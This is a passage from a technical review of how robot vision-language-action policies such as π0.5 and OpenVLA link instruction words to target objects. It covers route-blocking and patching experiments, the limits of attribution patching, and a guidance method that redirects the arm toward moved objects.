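Fine-tuning mainly reorganizes the text tokens in π0.5, while in OpenVLA it mainly changes the image tokens and the combined average. In the blocking results, OpenVLA's action tokens depend on direct access to the text, but π0.5's hardly do. Both findings can hold because text in π0.5 can also influence the movement through the image tokens, and training may have changed the text tokens for that purpose. In OpenVLA, the text positions collect information from the image tokens. *Encoded but Not in Control* reports a similar change in π0.5's instruction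 tokens, which went from clustering by object to clustering by scene.

CKA cannot show where the target is stored. Averaging over all image tokens would hide a signal found only in the few that show the banana. The researchers also used neutral prompts such as "A photo of a robot", followed by the task, instead of the prompts the policies receive when they act. They ran no baseline with random features or shuffled inputs, so it is hard to tell how large a change must be to be meaningful.

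### Which view fits which model

In MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, the evidence favours the word-token view. The mask ruled out binding in the image tokens, but not in the action expert. The patches show that text positions contain the target's current location before the expert reads them. OpenVLA probably works similarly, but nobody has run the swapped-object comparisons on it, so its text positions might hold a general description of the scene without singling out the requested object.

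For π0.5, the evidence better supports the view that language changes the image tokens. Those tokens carry the target's location in Swann and colleagues' scenes, and on LIBERO-Goal the policy performs as well with them alone as it does with the text. The text tokens also contain the location, so both views can be right about what π0.5 stores. They differ on which tokens the action tokens depend on, and the blocking results favour the image tokens.

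Results from the same model also support the scene view. On LIBERO-Spatial, π0.5 keeps most of its success when every route for the instruction is blocked, so an instruction that reaches the image tokens can still make little difference to what the arm does. Training data probably explain the contrast with the swapped objects. In most LIBERO suites, each scene appears with only one task, while DROID covers many scenes and tasks, so a policy trained on DROID benefits more from finding the named object.

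It is harder to tell whether the policies recall object positions from training. On the DROID table, the swapped layouts are evidence against recall, because the same words led the arm to different places. On LIBERO, Shi and colleagues could not have detected recall with any of their cuts, because every object was where the policy had learned to expect it.

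## Two competing routes from instruction to action in π0.5

To distinguish finding an object from remembering its location, Zhang and colleagues moved the objects and then cut one of π0.5's two routes at a time. The arm went to a different place depending on which route was left intact.

A reach again means that the gripper first closes on the requested object. Zhang and colleagues credit each close to the nearest object.

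### Six policies, two kinds of failure

Zhang and colleagues ran two tests on six policies, using five tasks from LIBERO-Object, the suite with only two training places for its targets.

In the swap test, the requested object trades places with another object and the instruction stays the same. In the new-request test, the scene stays the same and the instruction names another object in it. That object was chosen to have a different training place from the scene's usual target and to stand at neither place in the test, so the requested object, its training place and the scene's usual target are three separate destinations. The table counts where the gripper first closed, leaving out the few cases where it closed elsewhere.

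| Policy | Episodes per test | Swap: on the moved object | Swap: at its training place | New request: at the scene's usual target | New request: at the named object's training place | New request: on the named object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 0 | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 0 | 199 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
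| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 42 | 121 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

Five of the policies look alike in the swap test, going to the old place in 796 of 800 episodes. But with the new request, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and usually SmolVLA take the scene shortcut, while the three π models take the instruction shortcut and go to where the named object was in training.

Part of this split may come from the training data. The OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA versions in these tests were trained only on LIBERO-Object, where the task can always be identified from the scene. The π models were also trained on LIBERO-Goal, where a model needs the instruction to identify the task.

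π0.5 is the only policy that ever reached the swapped object. It must therefore have some way of finding an object that has moved, even though it usually goes to the old place.

### Does the name still find the object?

To see whether a policy can still locate an object from its name, Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly the name's tokens attend to the object's image patches. For an object *o*, name attention is

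$$\text{name attention}(o) = \frac{\text{average attention from the name to a patch of } o}{\text{average attention from the name to any patch}}$$

A value of 1 means that, patch for patch, the object gets no more of the name's attention than the rest of the picture. The main camera image has 256 patches. If the banana covers six of them, it gets 2.3 percent of the name's attention to that image at a value of 1, and 15 percent at a value of 6.4.

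The researchers moved each of nine objects to six new places. They repeated the measurement with a different object named in the instruction, to rule out objects that attract attention regardless of the instruction.

| Policy after LIBERO fine-tuning | Attention under the object's own name | Attention under another object's name |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 6.38 | 1.30 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1.50 | 1.43 |
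| SmolVLA | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| π0-FAST | 1.23 | 0.63 |
| π0 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

In π0.5, attention from an object's name in the instruction follows the object when it moves, but the arm still mostly goes to the old place. When the wine bottle moved, the share of the name's attention on its new position rose from 0 to 30 percent. Some of the name's attention still goes to the object's training place. In the new-request scenes, whatever stands there receives 2.3 times the average attention from the name, compared with 4.5 times for the named object itself.

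The three π models start from the same VLM, PaliGemma, in which name attention also follows a moved object. After robot pretraining but before fine-tuning on LIBERO, the base version of π0.5 keeps this ability at a similar level, while in the base versions of π0 and π0-FAST, name attention has already dropped below the image average. The difference remains after all three are fine-tuned on the same LIBERO demonstrations. So π0 lost the ability during robot pretraining, not during fine-tuning on scenes where objects have fixed places.

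Zhang and colleagues don't test which part of the pretraining made the difference. One possible cause is the web data that the π0.5 team mixed into the robot recordings. Some of it required the model to locate objects in pictures, which would have kept training that skill.

### From the word to the image tokens

Name attention concerns the information that word tokens receive, whereas the image route depends on what image tokens receive from the words. Zhang and colleagues tested the latter in the experiment described earlier, where they changed only the object's name. The image tokens on the two named objects changed more than the rest in π0.5 and less in π0.

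The test used 500 name changes per model, in opening frames where the requested object had already moved from its training position. The larger change in π0.5 therefore falls on the object's current position rather than its training position. It is present in the first few layers and appears in both the keys and the values. But the change in the rest of the picture is still more than half as large as the change at the objects.

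Together, the two measurements don't show which tokens match the name to the object first. The match could happen at the token for "banana", with the result then passed to the fruit's image patches, or it could happen at the patches themselves. Either way, π0.5's image tokens end up with information that depends on both the name and the current picture, and the cuts test whether that information affects the arm's movements.

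### Cutting one route at a time

In the first cut, Zhang and colleagues close the image route by stopping the image tokens of both cameras from attending to any instruction token. The instruction tokens can still attend to the image tokens, and the action tokens can still attend to both. The second cut closes the direct route by stopping the action tokens from attending to the instruction tokens, while the image tokens can still attend to the instruction. Each cut applies in every layer and attention head and at all ten steps that turn noise into movement.

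They also checked that each cut closes only the intended route. With no cut, the modified program produces exactly the same actions as the released policy. With the image route closed, shuffling the instruction's words did not change any image token's keys or values. With the direct route closed, overwriting the instruction's stored keys and values did not change the planned actions. Without the cuts, both manipulations had an effect in every episode. The instruction can still affect the actions through its length, which shifts the position numbers of the action tokens, but a difference of one token hardly changes the movement.

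The main experiment repeats the swap test with 200 episodes per condition. In two of the five tasks, the swap puts the requested object on the other training place. The arm might go there just because it learned to in training, so Zhang and colleagues don't count those closes as reaches. This leaves 120 episodes in which a reach can count, although they report all numbers out of 200.

| What π0.5 can no longer do | Reaches | Closes at the old place | Completed tasks |
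|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Image tokens read the instruction | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Action tokens read the instruction | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Either of them reads the instruction | 4 | 86 | 8 |
| Image tokens read the object's name | 0 | 119 | 3 |
| Action tokens read the object's name | 30 | 120 | 23 |

Blocking the image route eliminates every reach, so the reaches depend on the image tokens attending to the instruction. Blocking the direct route more than doubles the number of reaches and halves the number of times the gripper closes at the old place. A larger run with 250 episodes per condition shows the same pattern, with reaches falling from 35 to 0 when the image route is blocked and rising to 71 when the direct route is blocked.

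These results also bear on the word-token view. With the image route closed, π0.5's instruction tokens can still attend to the image, and its action tokens can still attend to the instruction tokens. MolmoAct2 gets the target's location through this path, but π0.5 makes no counted reaches with it. The instruction tokens may hold the object's current location, as Swann and colleagues' patches suggest for the DROID table, but that is not enough to bring the arm to the object on these tasks.

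Hiding only the object's name from the image tokens also eliminates every reach, but hiding only the name from the action tokens changes almost nothing. The action tokens must therefore be able to get whatever the direct route contributes from the instruction's other words. This works because the backbone has already passed information about the name into those words' tokens, much as MolmoAct2 stores the target's location in the tokens for full stops and articles.

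Closing the image route also reduces the action tokens' attention to the moved object's patches, to 54 percent of its usual level in the typical episode. Closing the direct route barely changes that attention, even though the arm then reaches the object far more often. The direct route therefore seems to compete with the image's influence without reducing the action tokens' attention to the object.

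In the original scenes, closing either route has little effect. With the direct route closed, π0.5 still reaches the object in 199 of 200 episodes. With the image route closed in the larger run, 213 of 250 reaches remain, and most of the lost reaches come from one task. Shi and colleagues found the direct route nearly dispensable because they tested it in scenes where both routes led to the same spot.

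### What the direct route carries

Cutting the direct route doesn't by itself show that the route carries a remembered place, because removing a strong input might simply make the action tokens rely more on the image. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the two groups of tokens different instructions. The image tokens received either the scene's instruction or none, while the action tokens received the scene's instruction, an instruction for a second object, or none. The second object's training place was always the other one.

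The experiment covered two swapped scenes, with 50 episodes per combination of instructions. In the alphabet soup scene, when the image tokens and action tokens both received the soup instruction, the arm closed at the soup's old place in 29 episodes. When the action tokens instead received the other instruction or none, the arm closed there in 9 episodes, and reaches rose from 21 to 41. When the image tokens received no instruction, the arm still closed at the old place in 29 episodes if the action tokens received the soup instruction, and in none if they did not.

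In the orange juice scene, when the image tokens read the juice's instruction and the action tokens read the second object's, 16 of the gripper's 50 first closes landed at the second object's training place. None did when the action tokens read the juice's instruction or no instruction. When the image tokens read no instruction, all 50 landed there if the action tokens read the second object's instruction, and 30 did if the action tokens read none either.

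This is good evidence that the direct route can supply a location the model learned to associate with particular words. It doesn't do so every time, since the juice's own instruction did not draw the arm to the juice's old location in the same way. The evidence also comes from only two scenes.

Even with both routes closed, the arm closes at the old place in 86 of 200 episodes. No information about the requested object can reach the movement in those episodes, so the picture alone must send the arm there. In the swap test, the scene shortcut and the instruction shortcut would send the arm to the same place, so the uncut policy's 119 closes there probably include some caused by each.

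π0 shows that the division of labour between the routes can differ. The table counts its first closes at the old place, again out of 200.

| What π0 can no longer do | Closes at the old place |
|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 197 |
| Action tokens read the instruction | 198 |
| Image tokens read the instruction | 126 |
| Either of them reads the instruction | 128 |

Closing the direct route makes no difference in π0, and leaving only that route open gives the same result as giving the policy no instruction. The remembered place therefore seems to influence the action through π0's image tokens. Zhang and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it fits their finding that a change of name alters π0's image tokens mostly away from the named objects. Image tokens can evidently encode a remembered place as well as which object matches the instruction, so an open image route does not guarantee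 that the arm goes to the right object. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that even in π0.5, information that has passed into the image tokens may sometimes bias the arm toward the remembered place.

### Why training leaves both routes in place

To stop the model from relying on the remembered position, training would have to penalize that reliance, and LIBERO hardly does. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the target moves between the 50 standard starting arrangements of each LIBERO-Object task. In six of the ten tasks it doesn't move at all, and in the other four it moves by at most 1.9 cm. In the demonstrations, the target starts within 5 mm of these positions.

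A simple model shows how little this teaches. Let *p* be the object's place in the current picture and *m* the place remembered for its name, and suppose that the arm heads for a weighted average of the two:

$$z = \lambda p + (1-\lambda)m, \qquad \lVert z - p \rVert = (1-\lambda)\,\lVert m - p \rVert$$

When *m* and *p* coincide, the error is zero for every λ, so training does not favor the picture over the memory. With a gap of 1.9 cm, a policy that relies entirely on memory (λ = 0) misses by 1.9 cm, an error it can correct once the wrist camera gets close. After a swap of 22 cm, a typical distance in these tests, the same policy misses by 22 cm. The real π0.5 usually goes to one place or the other, not in between, but the argument about training still applies.

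More training of this kind can even lower success when targets move. Ide and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 further on single tasks and tested it with targets moved by 4 to 12 cm, using only positions where a separate policy mostly succeeded. On one task, success in the standard arrangements stayed at 100 percent, while success at the new positions fell from 93.3 to 34.7 percent. The researchers didn't look inside the model, so we don't know which route changed.

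Small moves like these are a poor test of binding in any case. For three objects in LIBERO-Goal, Zhang and colleagues compared reaches by how far the object had moved:

| Policy | Under 20 cm | 20 to 30 cm | Over 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 80.0% | 50.0% | 3.0% |
| π0.5 | 100.0% | 55.0% | 24.0% |

π0 reaches many nearby objects although its name attention doesn't follow them. An arm on its way to the old place can apparently notice something close by and adjust. In π0.5, the action tokens' attention to the object grows as the gripper approaches it, which would help with corrections of this sort. Frequent looks help too: when Ide and colleagues had π0.5 carry out 10 actions between camera images instead of 50, its success at their new positions rose from 40.2 to 89.5 percent. The runs in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* in which π0.5 followed a target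 moved by 10 cm are therefore weak evidence that it matched the name to the object.

Scattering the objects during training removes the link between an object's name and its location, but policies can still learn another shortcut. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested policies in *ManipScope* on RoboTwin tasks whose demonstrations place coloured blocks anywhere in a 56 by 13 cm area. However, each task has one fixed goal, and the demonstrations always handle the red block first. When asked for the blue block, five of the six policies that qualified for the comparison never moved it first in 100 runs, and moved the red block first in 99. The sixth, a version of π0.5, moved the blue block first in 15 of 20 runs and the green block, when asked for it, in 19 of 20.

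All six had learned from the same demonstrations, so training on that data can produce the habit but doesn't always. π0.5's success with colours fits the finding that it kept the ability to match names to objects, but that ability is uneven. On a task with blocks of different sizes, π0.5 never moved the largest block first when asked to, and took the smallest in 17 of 20 runs. However, it rarely completed that task even with the ordinary instruction.

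### A disagreement about the original object

*Encoded but Not in Control* gave π0.5 the same kind of new request on LIBERO-Object and reports that the model went for the scene's original target in 86.5 percent of runs. In Zhang and colleagues' test, π0.5 did so in 18 percent of runs and mostly went to where the named object had been during training. The first result suggests the scene shortcut and the second suggests the instruction shortcut, though both tests used nominally the same model.

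Shared training places could explain part of this. Zhang and colleagues left out requests for which the two shortcuts lead to the same place, but *Encoded but Not in Control* used all five alternative objects in every scene.

Combining the two papers shows how many of its requests have this problem. The distances Zhang and colleagues measured divide the ten objects into two groups by training place. One group contains alphabet soup, ketchup, butter, milk and chocolate pudding, and the other contains cream cheese, salad dressing, BBQ sauce, tomato sauce and orange juice. According to the object lists in *Encoded but Not in Control*, exactly two of the five alternatives in each of the ten scenes belong to the original target's group.

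This explanation is an inference, since neither paper makes the comparison, and it accounts for less than half of the result. If every request had the same number of runs, the instruction shortcut could send the arm to the original object in at most 40 percent of all runs. To reach 86.5 percent, the arm must also have gone to the original object in more than three quarters of the runs in which the named object had the other training place.

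Li and colleagues ran the same replacements on the official LIBERO version of π0.5 and recorded which object the arm first moved by at least 5 cm.

| Where the named object stands | Runs | Moves the named object first | Moves the object at the named object's training place first |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the training place that the scene's target doesn't occupy | 100 | 99 | Not reported separately |
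| At neither training place | 400 | 49 | 295 |

They made the count in the last column only after seeing the results, but it agrees with Zhang and colleagues. It also limits how often the arm can have gone for the original object. Only 200 of the 500 requests named an object that shared its training place, and at most 57 other runs could have ended there, so the share is at most 51 percent, far below 86.5 percent.

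The studies agree more closely on how often π0.5 reaches the named object, but their results differ on where the arm goes when it fails. *Encoded but Not in Control* reports that π0.5 reached the named object in 13.0 percent of runs. Zhang and colleagues found the same rate in their larger set of new requests, taken from LIBERO-PRO, though 50 of the 65 reaches in that set came from a single request, for the alphabet soup.

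Different scoring is unlikely to explain that. *Encoded but Not in Control* counts committed approaches, which leaves some room for judgement, but π0.5 also completed the original task in 69.5 percent of its runs. The changed instruction also seems to have reached the policy, because random sentences lowered success in the same study. The studies may have used different versions of π0.5. Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both used the official release, while *Encoded but Not in Control* specifies only a version fine-tuned on all of LIBERO. For the official release, two separate studies now support the instruction shortcut on this suite.

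*Encoded but Not in Control* also shows one attention map in which the name "BBQ sauce" attends to the tomato sauce, the scene's original target, which the arm then grasps. The BBQ sauce is a poor example. In all ten frames that Zhang and colleagues examined for it, it received more attention under some other object's name than under its own, while the alphabet soup, butter, chocolate pudding and orange juice each received the most attention under their own names in every frame. The two sauces also occupied the same place in training, so an arm using the instruction shortcut would have grasped the tomato sauce too.

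## How far patching, blocking and probing can be trusted

Attribution patching saves compute by using gradients to estimate the results of real patching. Wulff and Cangelosi compared the two methods in the parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 that produce movement. The estimates agreed closely with the real results in GR00T N1.7 but were almost unrelated to them in π0.5, the model that most of the evidence on where binding happens comes from.

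### Five ways to change an instruction

The comparison uses 10,000 time steps drawn at random from recorded LIBERO-10 demonstrations, with five kinds of change to the instruction. The table shows each change applied to "put the banana on the left plate".

| Change | Example | Does the demonstrated movement still fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "place the banana on the left plate" | Yes |
| More general word | "put the fruit on the left plate" | Yes, unless there is other fruit |
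| Opposite direction | "put the banana on the right plate" | No |
| Absent object | "put the umbrella on the left plate" | No, the task is impossible |
| Empty instruction | (nothing) | Unclear |

Wulff and Cangelosi patched the states just after the attention step in each layer of the action expert. Their results therefore show how deep in the expert the instruction takes effect, but not whether it reached the expert through the image tokens or the instruction tokens.

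The study measured the error between the predicted velocity and the velocity that leads to the original demonstration. If the instruction is changed to name the plate on the right, a policy that correctly moves right gets a large error, but so does a policy whose movement the new word merely disrupts. The study can therefore show that words influence the movement, but not that the policy responds to them correctly. Showing that would require a demonstration of the changed task or a run in which the robot attempts it.

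Direction words had the largest estimated effects in the early layers of both policies, although only a few LIBERO-10 instructions contain one. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. A policy that uses the name to locate the object should respond very differently to these two changes, so the similar effects fit the scene shortcut that *Encoded but Not in Control* found in the same model.

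### Estimating a patch from a slope

Attribution patching replaces the real effect of a patch with a first-order approximation:

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) \;\approx\; \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

Here *a* is a state in the run with the changed instruction, δ is the difference between *a* and the clean state, and *M* is the error. The gradient is the slope of *M* at *a*, and the estimate assumes this slope stays the same all the way to the clean state.

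Estimating the effect of a patch from the gradient can miss most of it, as a small example shows. Suppose an action token divides its attention between two plates, and the direction word sets the score difference *s* between them. The right plate gets the weight $w = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The demonstration goes to the right plate, so let the error be $(1-w)^2$. With the word "right", *s* is 6 and the error is almost zero. With "left", *s* is −6, *w* is 0.0025 and the error is 0.995. Patching the state from the "right" run into the "left" run therefore changes the error by −0.995. But the slope of the error at *s* = −6 is only −0.0049, so multiplying it by the change of 12 in *s* gives an estimate of −0.059, which misses 94 percent of the effect.

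The softmax causes this because it is nearly flat when one score is far below the other. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight α becomes large only once its score has changed by about log(1/α). In the example, this change is about 6, or half the distance to the clean state.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use the next term of the approximation to detect such failures. With *H* for the curvature of *M* at *a*, their reliability score is

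$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\nabla_a M \cdot \delta|}$$

A score near zero means the estimate is probably good, but the error may be as large as the estimate when the score is near one. The example's score is about 6. Adding the curvature term improves the estimate to −0.41, which is still less than half the real effect.

Zhang and Wang tested language models with up to nine billion parameters. For the five most important components in each test, attribution patching had an average error of 7 to 69 percent of the range of true effects. Most of the error came from the layers after the patched component, so inspecting the component alone would not reveal it. In GPT-2, the method underestimated one attention head by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th instead of 7th. Its reliability score was 1.32, above the suggested threshold of 0.3. The correction can also overshoot,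 and in one test it raised the error from 22 to 47 percent. Splitting the change into five steps reduced the error to 18 percent.

### What this means for π0.5

The table shows how well attribution patching agreed with real patching in the two robot policies. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Policy | Correlation of effect sizes | Correlation of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
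| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5 without direction words | 0.097 | 0.251 |

For direction words in four of π0.5's layers, the estimates range from 0.0002 to 0.0013, while actual patching gives effects from about −0.05 to −0.35. A small slope and strong curvature in the opposite direction could cause this mismatch.

Some of the study's other conclusions therefore call for caution. Wulff and Cangelosi describe GR00T N1.7 as more sensitive to language than π0.5, but they compare estimated effects, which are systematically too small in π0.5. Their finding that π0.5 responds slightly more to verbs than to nouns rests on the same estimates. The evidence that π0.5's image tokens carry the target's location doesn't have this problem, because *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* ran more than 775,000 real patches across three models.

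In both policies, the estimated effects turn negative in some of the last layers. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that this may reflect self-repair, in which later components partly compensate for damage to an earlier one, as researchers have observed in language models. But the signs are hard to interpret. By the study's formula, a negative effect means that the clean state reduced the error, as one would expect if the policy uses the instruction. The self-repair explanation requires the opposite, with the changed instruction sometimes bringing the policy closer to the demonstration. The sizes of the effects are safer evidence than their signs. One could test self-repair directly by holding the later layers at their normal values during a patch and checking whether the effect grows.

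### Small changes with large effects

Wulff and Cangelosi also used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare how states are arranged under the original and changed instructions. In GR00T N1.7, swapping direction words had some of the largest estimated effects on the error but hardly changed the arrangement. Empty instructions changed it most. The researchers suspect that words such as "left" and "right" have very similar representations, so swapping them moves the state only a little.

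CKA could also miss a change in the states. It centres them first, so if a new word shifted every state by the same vector, CKA would stay at 1 however much the arm's movement changed. More generally, a patch's effect depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. A small shift can redirect the arm when a large one does nothing, if only the small one is along a direction that later layers use.

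The GR00T result makes it more plausible that a small mark on the requested object's image tokens could affect the output, even though Abhinandan and colleagues found that the change in image tokens was diffuse. To test for such a mark, researchers would need to measure the change along a direction that an intervention has shown to affect the output.

### When restoring image tokens stops helping

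The effect of a patch depends as much on its layer as on which tokens are patched. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, blurred, darkened or added noise to pictures until VLMs answered questions about them wrongly. They then replaced the image tokens' states with those from the clean picture, one layer at a time, to see whether the right answer returned, and did the same with the text tokens after the image. The table shows where each kind of patch crosses the halfway mark, after adjustment for its best or worst possible result.

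| Model | Layers | Restoring text starts to work | Restoring the image stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 28 | 12.3 | 14.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36 | 14.1 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 9.6 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 48 | 22.0 | 26.4 |
| Idefics3-8B | 32 | 8.6 | 10.6 |
| Mistral 3.1-24B | 40 | 13.1 | 15.6 |

The fractions come from interpolating between layers. By the layer in the last column, the relevant image information has usually already reached the text tokens, so restoring the image tokens comes too late. The image tokens may still contain the information, however. At the deepest layers tested in five of the models, restoring them corrected at most 1.2 percent of answers, yet probes on the image tokens were 79 to 89 percent as accurate for degraded pictures as for clean ones.

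In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. Probes identified the colour about equally well whether the model went on to answer "blue" or "yellow".

The image tokens' influence on the arm also fades in MolmoAct2's deeper layers, probably because the text tokens have finished reading the layout, not because the image tokens have lost it. The boundaries in the table don't carry over to π0.5, whose action tokens read the image tokens directly at every layer. The boundaries can also depend on the task. In Gemma 4, restoring the image keeps working about four layers deeper on one set of questions than on another.

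### Blocking creates unfamiliar states

Blocking attention removes information and also changes how strongly the model reads everything else. As Osaka and colleagues describe in their method, the softmax rescales the remaining weights so that they again add up to one. If the blocked tokens previously received a share *b* of a token's attention, each remaining weight becomes

$$a'_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1-b}$$

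π0.5's start marker receives up to 45 percent of the attention from some groups of tokens, so hiding it from such a group makes all the group's other weights about 1.8 times as large.

Unfamiliar states probably also explain why π0.5 did better on LIBERO-10 after two cuts than after one of them alone in Shi and colleagues' experiments. Shi and colleagues accept that failures under blocking are not equivalent to those a robot would have in an unfamiliar setting.

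One remedy is to block only three, five or seven neighbouring layers at a time, as they also did. Another is to replace a token instead of hiding it. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) replaces it with an average from the training data, which is closer to normal input than a vector of zeros. An average can still be unnatural, since the midpoint between "left" and "right" may not represent any direction. Using the state from a run with another real instruction avoids that problem.

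Patching can also put a model in a state it would not reach naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. If the natural states fill a disc of radius *r* centred on the origin, the points (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (*r*, *r*), which lies outside the disc, about 1.41*r* from its centre. Pasting the word tokens from one run beside the image tokens from another can create a similar mixture, even though each part is natural.

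Such a mixture is harmless if later layers ignore the unnatural part, but harmful if it activates a pathway the model never uses on real inputs, because that pathway might produce the behaviour the experimenter predicted. Grant, Han and colleagues reduced the problem with an extra training objective that keeps the edited states close to natural ones, but they present this as only a first step.

### Copies that hide each other

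Between the two boundaries in the table above, restoring either the image tokens or the text tokens rescues most answers. If two groups of tokens hold the same information, patching makes each look sufficient and blocking makes each look unnecessary. An experimenter who used only patching could therefore draw the opposite conclusion about the same tokens from one who used only blocking.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, restored components in five VLMs one at a time and then together to measure how much such effects overlap. On average, the joint effect was 0.32 times the sum of the individual effects. They attribute the gap to redundancy, but some of it may come from effects that cancel out. The sum ignores the signs of the effects, and among the components that normally support correct answers, 17 to 39 percent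 of the individual effects went in the opposite direction even when the model answered correctly.

The remedy is to test groups both separately and together. In π0.5, blocking both routes from the instruction to the action tokens showed what the policy could do from the scene alone, which blocking only one route could not show.

Some tests that seem separate are also the same test. Bhutani and colleagues point out that pasting degraded image tokens into a clean run creates the same mixture as pasting clean text tokens into a degraded run. "The image tokens are no longer needed" and "the text tokens are sufficient" therefore describe the same result.

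### One moment or a whole task

Tests on recorded frames can't show whether the arm would correct itself or drift away from the target. Results also depend on when in the task the frame was recorded. At a randomly chosen step in a LIBERO-10 demonstration, the arm may already be carrying a mug to the plate, so the image shows what the task is and the instruction adds less. Patching at the first time step avoids this problem but misses whatever happens during the grasp.

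Grant and colleagues instead replaced states at every time step of a robot's run. This shows what the robot ends up doing, but the recorded states can stop matching the scene as the arm moves. It makes sense to use the first frame to find the tokens and layers that matter, repeat the patch at later stages, and check the result in complete runs.

### Many tokens at once

Larger patches usually have larger effects, but they show less precisely where the information is. In π0.5, replacing what the action expert reads at one layer moves the arm's path at most just over 35 percent of the way to the other object. Doing so at three neighbouring layers moves it more than 70 percent.

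The choice of which tokens to patch can change the conclusion. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched only the last token, at most 1 percent of answers changed from the colour in the picture to the usual colour. When they patched the whole sequence, 60 to 84 percent did. In most models, patching the image tokens alone produced nearly all of this effect. Qwen2-VL-7B was an exception: patching the image tokens changed 57 of 100 answers, patching the text tokens changed none, and patching both changed 82. Testing the two groups only separately would have missed the part of the effect that needed both.

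Searching for a small set of tokens that is enough to rescue answers gives a more precise location. In four of the models that Bhutani and colleagues tested, restoring 12 to 23 image tokens inside the vision encoder rescued half as many answers as restoring all of them. When tokens were chosen at random, roughly four to fifteen times as many were needed for the same result. They ranked the tokens by attribution patching and then checked the ranking with real patches, which is sensible because attribution patching gives only an estimate that can be wrong.

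The positions of even a precise set of tokens may not show where the object is. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, traced which image tokens affect VLMs' answers and found that highly influential ones often lie outside the target region. The same could be true of the tokens that carry the target's location in π0.5. An experimenter could test this by patching only the banana's tokens and comparing the result with that of patching the same number of background tokens.

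## Changing the goal from inside the model

Patching redirects a robot by copying in an internal state from another run, so it requires a run in which the robot already had the desired goal. Correcting a robot while it is working calls for a method that doesn't need such a run. Researchers have tried several of these methods, which act at different points between the instruction and the movement.

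| Where the edit acts | What it does | Does it change which object the arm goes for? |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted velocity, one route at a time | Strengthens the image route and removes the direct route | Yes, in simulation |
| The finished movement | Strengthens the whole instruction | Yes, but sometimes toward the wrong object |
| Neurons in the backbone | Turns up a concept such as "slow" | Mixed results; mostly it changes speed and height |
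| All backbone tokens together | Adds the same vector to each | Yes, where the policy had no clear preference |
| Selected tokens | Changes a few features of their states | Yes, in the first predicted movement |
| The action expert | Dampens patterns that go with failure | Not tested |

### Strengthening one route and removing the other

Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), from Zhang and colleagues, uses their route cuts to correct π0.5. It requires no training and no object locations.

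At each of π0.5's ten steps from noise to movement, PSG predicts the velocity *v* three times from the same unfinished movement: once normally, once with the main camera's image tokens unable to read the object names, and once with the action tokens unable to read any of the instruction. The differences measure what each route contributes:

$$v_g = v - v[\text{image tokens can't read names}], \qquad v_d = v - v[\text{action tokens can't read instruction}]$$

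PSG then replaces the normal velocity with

$$\tilde v = v + a\,v_g - b\,v_d, \qquad a = 5,\; b = 1$$

Since *b* is 1, subtracting $v_d$ leaves exactly the velocity that π0.5 predicts without the direct route. PSG then adds five times the image route's contribution. It does not change the opening and closing of the gripper.

Suppose that the banana was always on the left in training and is now on the right. Count movement to the right as positive. The normal velocity is −4, so the arm is heading for the old place. It would be −4.6 if the image tokens couldn't read the name and −1.5 if the action tokens couldn't read the instruction. The image route therefore contributes $v_g = 0.6$, a weak pull to the right, and the direct route contributes $v_d = -2.5$, a strong pull to the left:

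$$\tilde v = -4 + 5(0.6) - (-2.5) = 1.5$$

The arm now goes right. In this example neither correction would be enough alone, because the first gives −1 and the second −1.5.

### What the correction achieves

When objects in LIBERO-Object swap positions, PSG raises the share of runs in which π0.5 reaches the requested object from 22.0 to 52.6 percent, and task success from 16.6 to 40.8 percent. In 153 of the 500 paired runs, PSG reached the object and the released policy did not, while the reverse never happened. But the gains vary widely across objects, as the percentages below show (50 runs per object).

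| Requested object | Reached, π0.5 → PSG | Task completed, π0.5 → PSG |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet soup | 42 → 84 | 38 → 72 |
| Cream cheese | 100 → 100 | 94 → 100 |
| Butter | 50 → 100 | 28 → 100 |
| Milk | 0 → 92 | 0 → 82 |
| Chocolate pudding | 0 → 48 | 0 → 40 |
| Orange juice | 28 → 100 | 6 → 14 |
| Tomato sauce | 0 → 2 | 0 → 0 |
| BBQ sauce | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Salad dressing | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Ketchup | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

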